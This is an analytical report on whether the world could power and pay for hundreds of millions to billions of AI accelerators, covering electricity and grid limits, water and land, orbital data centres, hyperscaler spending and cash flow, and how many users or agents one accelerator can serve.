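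Some of Shiller's scenarios go far above it. In the middle one, world capacity levels off at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second by 2050, after computing per dollar has improved 16-fold. If computing per watt improved by the same factor, that capacity would use about 20% of today's electricity by his method, or 40% with the missing overhead included. Power would then matter a great deal, though the supply will probably have grown considerably by 2050.

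### What AI uses now

Ostrovsky says AI computing drew "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026 and compares that with New York state's peak demand. Aigazine's *AI data center power hits 30 GW* reports Epoch's estimate of about 30 gigawatts. If every site ran at full capacity, that would be 0.8% of the world's electricity generation, or less than 4 watts per person.

The IEA's electricity figures cover all data centres, including those that store files and run websites. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Their consumption rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, while consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA then expected 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts the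 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

AI sites would use about half of all data-centre electricity in 2030, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. The IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, which implies that they used about 160 TWh in 2025, a third of the data-centre total that year.

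Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts the world's data centre capacity at about 120 gigawatts and reports that the IEA expects another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Adding those 90 gigawatts to what AI has today gives roughly 125 gigawatts, enough for about 38 million packages, or 340 million H100e, if all of it went to Rubins.

The growth trend for computing implies much higher power demand. Capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so if efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, power must grow about 1.8-fold a year to keep up. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 needed roughly 30 gigawatts. On these trends, the world would have a billion H100e in spring 2030, and they would need about 370 gigawatts, three times the IEA's figure for AI. One H100e per person, reached in 2032, would need about 1,400 gigawatts.

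So either computing will grow more slowly than it has, or the IEA's forecast is too low. The IEA says it has moderated its outlook because packaging, memory and power equipment are in short supply. But other forecasts have risen quickly. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, and Epoch AI once estimated American AI capacity at 5 gigawatts and forecast more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that American capacity could reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continued.

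### How fast the supply of electricity can grow

The IEA expects world electricity demand to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, 50% more than the yearly increase over the past decade. Solar power alone should add around 600 TWh a year, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026). The table shows how many years of such growth each target would use up if no other electricity use grew.

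| Target | Electricity needed (TWh a year) | Years of total growth | Years of solar growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion H100e, supplied by Rubins | 3,200 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 billion H100 packages | 12,300 | 11 | 20 |
| One H100e per person, supplied by Rubins | 27,000 | 24 | 45 |
| 1 billion Rubin packages | 29,000 | 27 | 49 |
| One H100 package per person | 102,000 | 93 | 170 |

Electric cars, air conditioners and factories will take most of the new electricity. But 1,100 TWh a year is a forecast of demand, and the power industry could probably build faster if buyers asked for more.

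China shows how much faster electricity demand can grow. The IEA expects the country, with 1.4 billion people, to add about 2,600 TWh of demand by 2030, or roughly 520 TWh a year. If the whole world added as much per person, it would gain about 3,100 TWh a year. Powering a billion H100s would then take four years of growth, and powering one per person would take 33 years. China's own growth would power about 18 million more Rubins each year, but US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country.

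The United States has more AI data centres than any other country, but its electricity consumption is growing much more slowly than China's or India's. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that consumption will rise in 2026 by close to 2% in the United States, 5.5% in China and 7% in India. The American increase is about 10 gigawatts of average demand, and the IEA attributes around half of American growth to data centres, or about 5 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expected the country to add 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the same year. Much of the gap could be explained by new data centres filling slowly and running below capacity on average, but some of the sites Patel counted may also open late.

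Figures for new power stations can look much larger than these, but they overstate the power available for accelerators. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports a projection by Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, that the world will add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in ten years, compared with 5,000 in the previous ten. That would be enough for 3.6 billion Rubins if the new plants always ran at full power and all their output were extra. But a solar panel produces only 15 to 20% of its rated power on average, because of nights and clouds, and many of the new plants will replace old coal plants.

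### Waiting for the grid

Data centres need grid connections as well as enough power stations. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power stations, batteries and large customers, are waiting for a grid connection. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have proposed data centres whose combined capacity far exceeds the peak demand the local grid can now support. The IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

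Transformers, which change the voltage between a power line and a building, used to arrive 6 to 12 months after being ordered. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* reports that they now take two to four years, and up to five for the largest. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Some finished data centres therefore have no power.

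Gas turbines now take about five years to be delivered, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, an analysis of the agency's spring report. Orders rose 70% in 2025. Manufacturers are expanding existing factories but, like chipmakers, have been wary of building many new ones. In response, large buyers reserve equipment early. Patel says a big part of Google's 2026 investment budget went to deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

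### Can AI companies find enough power anyway?

Patel thinks they could be. UDN's *全球算力成長恐被 EUV 掐住 可能跟不上資料中心擴建速度* summarises his argument that power is an important constraint but one engineers can solve. Data centres that can't get a grid connection or a standard gas turbine could use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Many companies make such equipment, which is not true of EUV tools.

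Ostrovsky reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, arguing that electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can outbid most other customers for power. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days by installing gas turbines. But the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung diseases, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis.

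Existing grids may also have more room than the queues suggest. Power companies build them for the few hours each year when demand peaks, so much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if American data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid could supply them with 76 gigawatts. That would run about 23 million Rubins. Few data centres do this yet, since idle accelerators earn nothing and the technical problems are considerable.

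The opposing view is that power is the main limit. Tom's Hardware, for example, sums up the IEA's findings by calling grids, rather than chips, "the real bottleneck". The IEA does not go that far, since it also lists packaging and memory among the shortages. But its research does give reasons to doubt that gas plants beside data centres can replace the grid quickly.

A plant that serves only one data centre has no other plants to back it up when an engine fails, and an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of the centre's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. By the spring of 2026, developers had proposed about 70 gigawatts of onsite power, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction. The IEA expects onsite gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, enough for 5 to 8 million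 Rubins.

Plans have grown since then. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August the United States had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres, compared with 11 in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world. If developers built all 180 gigawatts as onsite plants, with the extra capacity the IEA recommends, the plants could power about 32 to 42 million Rubins. That is less than half the lowest threshold of 100 million packages, though it equals nearly 300 to 380 million H100e.

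Nuclear power will contribute later, if at all. Data-centre operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges*. Developers don't expect those reactors to be running before the 2030s.

Patel's case is convincing at the scale he has in mind, tens of gigawatts a year in one rich country, but much weaker for a billion packages. Gas plants now produce a little over a fifth of the world's electricity, or about 800 gigawatts on average. Gas generation would have to almost triple to run a billion H100s, and grow fivefold to run a billion Rubins. Engines from ships and aircraft can fill a gap of a few years, but they burn the same kinds of fuel and can't change totals of that size.

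### Heat, water and land

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. In a modern data centre, liquid coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips, passes its heat to a separate stream of water, and returns to the plates. The water then releases the heat outdoors. Cooling is difficult mainly because the heat is so concentrated. The IEA says that a rack in an AI data centre, which is the size of a large refrigerator, produces as much heat as 30 household gas boilers.

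The amount of water needed depends on how data centres release the heat outdoors. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling an H100 entirely by evaporation would use about 50 litres a day. A billion H100s would use 18 cubic kilometres a year, around 0.5% of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and wells. One per person would use about 4%. Those amounts are manageable worldwide but could strain water supplies in a dry region with many data centres. Operators can instead keep the water in sealed pipes and cool it with fans, as in a car radiator. This uses almost no water but more electricity.

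Solar power would need far more land than the data centres. A large solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. An H100 therefore needs 140 square metres, about half a tennis court, and a Rubin needs 330. A billion H100s would need 140,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Greece, and one H100 per person would need about the area of South Africa.

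Gas plants would need little land but would emit a lot of carbon dioxide. At 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, typical of an efficient plant, powering a billion H100s would emit about 5 billion tonnes a year, an eighth of the world's current energy emissions. The accelerators' heat itself would hardly warm the planet. Spread over the Earth's surface, the 11.6 TW from one H100 per person is 0.02 watts per square metre, less than 1% of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have already added.

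### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX, Google and several start-ups have proposed putting accelerators on satellites. In a suitable orbit the sun shines almost all the time, so a solar panel produces several times as much energy as it would on the ground and doesn't need batteries for the night. A satellite also needs no land or grid connection.

Whether this could pay depends mostly on the launch price. Suppose that a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, about as light as today's communications satellites, and that a Rubin needs 3 kilowatts in orbit. Launching the 60 kilograms needed for each package would cost $90,000 to $180,000 at present prices of very roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram. Five years of electricity for the same package on the ground costs about $12,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The launch price would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram for the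 savings on electricity to cover it. Supporters expect large reusable rockets to bring prices down steeply. They can also argue that a company facing a five-year wait for a turbine would pay extra to start sooner.

Patel doubts that orbital data centres will make economic sense within the next ten years. Accelerators fail often, and technicians can't easily replace them in orbit as they can on the ground. Sending data between satellites and to the ground is also expensive. His objections would apply even if launches became cheap, and an accelerator in orbit would need the same scarce wafers and memory as one on the ground.

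Maintaining a billion Rubins in orbit would mean launching 200 million replacements a year, weighing 12 million tonnes in total. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year. At 100 tonnes per rocket, the replacements would take about 330 launches a day. Maintaining a billion H100e would take about 36 launches a day.

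## What would billions of accelerators cost, and who could pay?

Installing a billion Rubin packages at late-2026 prices would cost about $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Enough Rubins to match the computing power of a billion H100s would cost about $19 trillion. The AI industry's capital spending was a little over $1 trillion in 2026, according to Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*.

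### The price of one installed accelerator

Whoever installs an accelerator also has to pay for its share of the server, the network, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the whole cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power that servers and network equipment draw. Servers and networking cost $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion. Per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling, the whole cost is about $30 billion. An H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts of total site power, so installing one costs about $42,000. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* puts the cost of xAI's first Colossus site at $7 billion. The site has 200,000 chips, mostly of the H100's generation, so the cost per chip is $35,000.

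Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. This gives an estimated cost of $47 billion, or $32,000 per H100e, for Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch's database. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, comes to $48,000 per H100e because its chips do less computing per watt.

Rubin sites seem to cost more per watt. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, expects a one-gigawatt site to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. With 72 packages in each rack, the racks would cost $126,000 per package and the rest of the site $57,000 per package. Patel's figure of $50 billion for 300,000 packages works out to $167,000 each, while Epoch's constant cost per watt would give only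 $100,000. More expensive memory probably explains part of the difference.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cost per package | $35,000–42,000 | $72,000–82,000 | $167,000–184,000 |
| Installed cost per H100e | $35,000–42,000 | $29,000–33,000 | $19,000–20,000 |

The higher Blackwell figure comes from the brokerage Bernstein, which estimated $5.9 million per rack and $35 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Nvidia was then giving a figure of $50 to 60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein suspected was for later generations. Foxconn's estimate for Rubin fits that explanation.

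None of these figures includes new power stations. Gas plants would add very roughly $2 to 3 billion per gigawatt, or about 5%.

### The thresholds in dollars

The next table uses a cost of $170,000 per Rubin and compares each total with world output of about $120 trillion a year. To estimate replacement costs, it assumes that servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost and last five years, and that buildings last 20 years.

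| Threshold | Install, if it means packages | Replace, per year | Install, if it means H100e | Replace, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $17 trillion (14%) | $2.6 trillion (2%) | $1.9 trillion (1.6%) | $0.3 trillion (0.2%) |
| 1 billion | $170 trillion (1.4 times) | $26 trillion (22%) | $19 trillion (16%) | $2.9 trillion (2.4%) |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | $1,400 trillion (12 times) | $215 trillion (1.8 times) | $157 trillion (1.3 times) | $24 trillion (20%) |

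Tom's Hardware's $3 trillion for 100 million GPUs assumed much cheaper ones.

Electricity adds less than a tenth to the replacement bill. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American industrial price that Epoch AI uses, running a Rubin constantly at full power would cost about $2,400 a year. Running a billion of them would cost $2.4 trillion a year, and running a billion H100e would cost about $270 billion. Foxconn expects an annual power bill of $1.3 billion per gigawatt, or about $5,000 per Rubin, which implies a price of nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

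### How long will an accelerator last?

Replacing a billion Rubins would cost $41 trillion a year if servers lasted three years and $17 trillion if they lasted eight. For a billion H100e, the corresponding figures are $4.6 trillion and $1.9 trillion. The annual cost therefore depends as much on service life as on purchase price, and investors disagree about how long servers will last.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spreads the cost of most servers over six years in its accounts. The investor Michael Burry argues that three years or less would be realistic. In his March interview, Patel explained the reasoning for a shorter life, which is that every two years or so Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50 to 100%. By that reasoning, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should be worth $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because customers could do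 the same work more cheaply on new chips.

Rents rose. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, but Patel had seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent one for another two or three years. He argues that in a shortage the rent depends on what a chip can earn, and that newer models let an H100 produce more and better text than it could when it was new.

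This is good evidence that chips have long useful lives during a shortage, but a world with billions of accelerators would probably no longer have a shortage. Burry's argument would then be stronger, unless chip designs were also improving more slowly. Owners short of electricity would have another reason to scrap old chips, since Rubins do almost four times as much computing per watt as H100s.

### What the cloud companies are spending

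The largest cloud companies' capital spending was $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and is estimated at $777 billion for 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own plans for 2026.

| Company | Planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
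| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Oracle spent another $55.7 billion in its last fiscal year, which brings the total close to Vanguard's. Only some of the money buys accelerators. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, and some of the spending pays for sites that will open in later years. If all $730 billion had gone to installed Rubins, it would have bought about 4.3 million.

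None of the four companies plans to cut spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since spring 2023, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before investment) had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

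In that quarter, the five companies spent $230 billion, more than the $199 billion their operations brought in, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that their spending also exceeded their cash flow over the first nine months as a whole, by $556.9 billion to $542.9 billion. This was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011.

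Amazon had the largest free cash flow shortfall, about $33.5 billion in the quarter, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Epoch's trends implied that free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta would turn negative in 2027, but both companies reached that point earlier. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of TPUs for sale. The companies' combined free cash flow could turn positive again in the fourth quarter, when Amazon collects much of its cash.

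The companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years, but they now have to find money elsewhere. The five cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, and Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. AI-related dollar bond sales had reached about $419 billion by mid-October, roughly 90% more than in all of 2025. S&P, a credit-rating agency, expects six large AI builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

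Suppliers are also financing their customers. Nvidia guarantees $3.5 billion of its customers' loans and may support OpenAI with as much as $250 billion, according to press reports collected in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Telecoms equipment makers did much the same in the late 1990s and lost both the sales and the loans when their customers failed.

Lenders have not yet stopped funding AI growth. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Shareholders were less patient in October, when Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results, their worst day since the company listed.

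Cash flow alone would fall far short of the thresholds. The five companies' operations bring in roughly $720 billion a year, enough to maintain about 28 million Rubins if they spent all of it on that. Patel forecasts $11 trillion of AI investment from 2024 to 2029, including $5 trillion of credit, according to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* He expects roughly 245 gigawatts to open from 2026 to 2029, enough to run about 74 million Rubins. So even with trillions of dollars of borrowing, his forecast falls short of 100 million packages this decade, although it would supply more than 600 million H100e.

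### What an accelerator has to earn

Lenders and shareholders will eventually expect AI revenue to cover the cost of the hardware and a return on their investment. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of Blackwells costs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, or about $16,000 a year per package. The annual cost would be about $13 billion per gigawatt if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

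Epoch counts a yearly cost of 24 cents for each dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. By this method, a $170,000 Rubin costs $35,000 a year, or about $37,000 with electricity. Market rents are similar. Patel says computing capacity rents for $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, or $33,000 to $50,000 per Rubin. The yearly cost per H100e is about $12,000 for an actual H100, $6,500 for Blackwell and $4,100 for Rubin.

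The best AI companies already earn more than this. Patel says Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, which would be $165,000 per Rubin. In March, his figures had implied only about $1.50 of new revenue for each dollar Anthropic spent on inference. He says the company became profitable in the second quarter.

The industry as a whole was much further from covering its costs, at least in the spring. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites venture capitalist David Cahn's calculation that AI needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify the infrastructure being built, while direct AI revenue was $50 to 100 billion. AI sales have grown quickly since, and Cahn's comparison leaves out some of the benefit. Meta, for example, uses accelerators to improve its advertising and reports the gains as advertising revenue.

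Anthropic's revenue per megawatt couldn't hold across billions of accelerators. At that rate, a billion Rubins would earn $165,000 each a year, or $165 trillion in total, which is more than world output. Revenue per accelerator would fall as capacity became plentiful, because customers pay for the most valuable uses first and competition among AI companies would lower prices.

### What each person would have to pay

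One Rubin for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would require revenue of $37,000 per person per year, more than double world output per person, which is about $14,500. One H100e per person would require $4,100 per person per year, or about $340 a month.

People now spend far less than that on phones and internet service. The smartphones shipped in 2025 cost about $570 billion. Phone and internet service costs roughly another $1.5 trillion a year, so the total is about $250 per person. Spending the same amount again on AI would pay for about 500 million H100e, or 56 million Rubins.

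Employers could pay more than consumers. The world's roughly 3.6 billion workers earn about $60 trillion a year, or around half of world output. If employers paid for one H100e for every person in the world, it would cost them about $9,500 per worker, over half of the average worker's annual earnings of $17,000. But costs and wages vary so much between countries that the world average doesn't show which employers are most likely to buy. An American firm paying someone $70,000 a year could afford a Rubin that did most of that person's job, while a firm in India usually could not.

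### Could wages pay for it?

The optimistic case is that AI companies will compete for the $60 trillion the world spends on labour, not just for software budgets. If AI sales reached 10% of that, or $6 trillion a year, they would support about 160 million Rubins (nearly 1.5 billion H100e). Supporting a billion Rubins would take $37 trillion a year, more than 60% of all labour income. AI could also add to output instead of replacing workers, which would leave more money to spend.

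Patel's interviewer guessed that a gigawatt of computing capacity might one day do the work of a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 per worker, that would be worth $100 billion a year, well above the $10 to 15 billion it costs to rent the capacity. But the guess depends on how much computing it takes to do one worker's job, and nobody knows that yet. AI companies would also collect only part of the value. Patel says that most of it now goes to their customers, and that adding a million software engineers would lower pay in that profession.

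In the pessimistic case, investment levels off at a few per cent of output, as it did in earlier building booms. British railway investment peaked at roughly 7% of national output in the 1840s, and American telecoms investment at a little over 1% around 2000. Epoch AI calculates that investment in computing infrastructure was already 1.4% of American output in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The next table shows how many accelerators the world could maintain if it invested a fixed share of its output at current Rubin prices and servers lasted five years.

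| Share of world output | Dollars a year | Rubin packages | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 46 million | 420 million |
| 3% | $3.6 trillion | 140 million | 1.25 billion |
| 7% | $8.4 trillion | 320 million | 2.9 billion |

A worldwide boom on the scale of Britain's railways would therefore sustain more than a billion H100e but only a third of a billion packages. The spending would also have to continue indefinitely, because most of an AI data centre's value is in servers that need replacing within several years. Railway companies could stop building and keep using their track for decades.

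Analysts expect something close to the first row. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is that the cloud companies' spending will level off at $1.1 to 1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But such forecasts have been unreliable recently. Between January and July, analysts raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 spending from $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

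The optimists have the stronger evidence for the next few years, because AI revenue is growing and leading companies earn more from their computing than it costs. For the optimists to be right about a billion packages at current prices, AI would have to earn most of what the world now pays its workers, or raise world output enormously.

### Cheaper computing

The cost of a billion H100e will fall as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rises 37% a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. The cost of complete systems has fallen more slowly. The installed cost per H100e roughly halved in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, so each dollar bought about 20% more computing every year. The next table applies both rates to one H100e per person.

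| Year | Cost to install, at 20% a year | Cost to install, at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $157 trillion | $157 trillion |
| 2030 | $76 trillion | $45 trillion |
| 2034 | $37 trillion | $13 trillion |

By 2034, replacing the hardware would cost $2 to 6 trillion a year, or about 2 to 5% of today's world output. At the faster rate, the world could afford one H100e per person even if AI investment's share of output never rose above the current US share, give or take a few tenths of a per cent. The yearly cost per person, including financing and electricity, would be about $330 at the faster rate and $950 at the slower one.

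If package prices kept doubling every five years, the trend Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the cost of installing a billion of the newest packages would rise to about $340 trillion in 2031.

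## How much computing could one person use?

Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day needs roughly one three-thousandth of a current accelerator, and an AI agent that runs continuously needs about one fiftieth. To use a whole accelerator, a person would have to run around fifty such agents at once or watch video that a model generates in real time.

### What a ChatGPT user takes today

OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Around a billion people used its products, so there was about one H100e for every 575 users.

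OpenAI doesn't publish a chip count, but it has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from that capacity, assuming that OpenAI rents the same mix of Nvidia chips that the rest of the market buys. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, so the capacity-based total is probably about right.

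About half of this capacity went to research and training. The other half, used for inference, comes to one H100e for about 1,150 people, or roughly 1 watt each. That overstates how much computing a ChatGPT user uses, because the same chips also run coding agents and serve companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products. The total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Those could add as much as a quarter, but they serve Microsoft's customers rather than ChatGPT users.

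### Why so many people can share an accelerator

People leave the hardware idle most of the time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025, or four to five per user, and assumes an average of 4,000 tokens per message. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word.) At 20 tokens per second, four messages take 13 minutes, less than 1% of the day.

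Batching also helps, because the hardware reads each parameter once for many people's requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a GB200 rack of 72 accelerators. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The rack's memory delivers 576,000 gigabytes per second, so reading all the parameters takes 0.868 milliseconds for each token, or 868 milliseconds for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

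To serve a second person at the same time, the rack only has to read one more key-value cache, which adds half a millisecond to the whole answer for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Answering a hundred people at once would therefore take about 920 milliseconds, only slightly longer than answering one.

Each person's prompt and answer take about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic to process. Beyond roughly 870 people, the rack therefore spends longer calculating than reading from memory, and adding more people no longer raises its total output. In theory each person would still get over 700 tokens per second at that point, far more than anyone can read, so an operator can keep adding people and let the speed fall.

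Real systems do worse than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the runs reached about 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated memory speed. Allowing for those losses, it estimates that a GB200 rack could produce 400,000 output tokens per second, or about 5,600 per accelerator.

Measurements on a larger model are lower. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports tests from May 2026 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The published figures count both prompt and answer tokens. The prompts were eight times as long as the answers, so about a ninth of the tokens were output. The last two columns apply that fraction to the results for the GB300, the rack version of the B300.

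| Speed for each person (tokens per second) | All tokens per second, per accelerator | Output tokens per second, per accelerator | People receiving an answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,608 | 1,180 | 74 |
| 20 | 9,401 | 1,045 | 52 |
| 25 | 7,208 | 800 | 32 |
| 32 | 3,570 | 400 | 12 |
| 50 | 941 | 105 | 2 |

The same tests show that dedicating a GPU to one person would be wasteful. With a single request on 16 GB200 accelerators, each accelerator handled 33 tokens per second, at a cost of $18.72 per million tokens. With 4,096 requests on 32 accelerators, each handled 8,933 tokens per second, at 7 cents per million. Each accelerator did about 270 times as much work, but each answer arrived at about a fifth of the speed.

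### Coding agents need more memory

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and edits code over hundreds of steps, and its working text grows as it does so. Most of that text stays the same between steps, so the accelerator can keep the cache for the earlier text in memory and process only the new text. Its memory then limits how many agents it can serve at once.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The test replays recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests that average 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the service becomes too slow. At the most relaxed setting, most requests must run at 20 tokens per second or faster, and nearly all must start within 10 seconds. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one GB300 served 57.5 agents at that setting and one H200 served 1.4.

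Nvidia tuned the GB300 for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, so the H200 could probably do better. But the gap is still about 16-fold. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, so it supports 23 agents per H100e, compared with 1.4 for the H200.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, got a similar number from different sessions. They replayed their own company's coding work, in which the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 each. Their memory had room for 43 million tokens of cache, about 112,000 per session. B200s had room for about half as many tokens and reached the same limit at about half as many sessions.

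### Four kinds of use

The next table assumes DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300s, at 20 tokens per second. It rounds the agent tests to 50 agents per accelerator.

| Use | People per accelerator | Accelerators per person | Packages for 8.3 billion people | The same in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chat | 2,800 | 0.0004 | 3 million | 7 million |
| A working day with a coding agent | 100 | 0.01 | 83 million | 210 million |
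| One always-on agent | 50 | 0.02 | 166 million | 420 million |
| A hundred always-on agents | 0.5 | 2 | 17 billion | 42 billion |
| Continuous video generation | 1 | 1 | 8.3 billion | 21 billion |

The estimate for chat assumes that each person sends four messages a day, that each message takes 4,000 tokens, and that the hardware runs at half capacity on average because demand has peaks. This works out to one H100e for every 1,100 people, almost the same as OpenAI's actual inference capacity. The match is partly luck, since many of OpenAI's chips were older and its models may be larger or smaller than assumed.

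The estimate of 100 people per accelerator assumes that each person's agent runs for half of an eight-hour working day and that everyone works the same hours. If companies could spread the load perfectly across time zones, an accelerator could serve 300 people. But some employees already use more tokens than one such agent would produce. An agent writing 20 tokens per second for four hours produces about 290,000 tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that the average Meta employee uses about a million output tokens a day. At that rate, with everyone working the same hours, an accelerator would serve about 30 people.

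Greg Brockman had always-on agents in mind when he spoke of 10 billion GPUs, but by these tests fifty people's agents could share one GPU. A Blackwell package costs $16,000 a year, so each agent would cost about $320 a year. It would draw around 45 watts, as much as a laptop. A hundred agents would cost $32,000 a year and draw more than 4 kilowatts.

Video gains much less from batching, because generating each frame takes so much arithmetic that a single viewer can keep an accelerator busy. In 2025, small models could generate low-resolution video about as fast as it plays on one high-end accelerator, and larger models were many times slower. A rough guess is therefore one accelerator per stream, though high-quality video might need ten or more.

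The number of agents affects the result most. The table below shows how the result changes when we vary one assumption at a time, starting from a person with a single always-on agent.

| Change | Accelerators per person |
|---|---|
| 100 agents instead of 1 | 100 times as many |
| H200s instead of GB300s | 40 times as many |
| 50 tokens per second instead of 20 | about 25 times as many |
| A model twice the size | very roughly twice as many |
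| 4 hours a day, spread evenly around the clock | a sixth as many |

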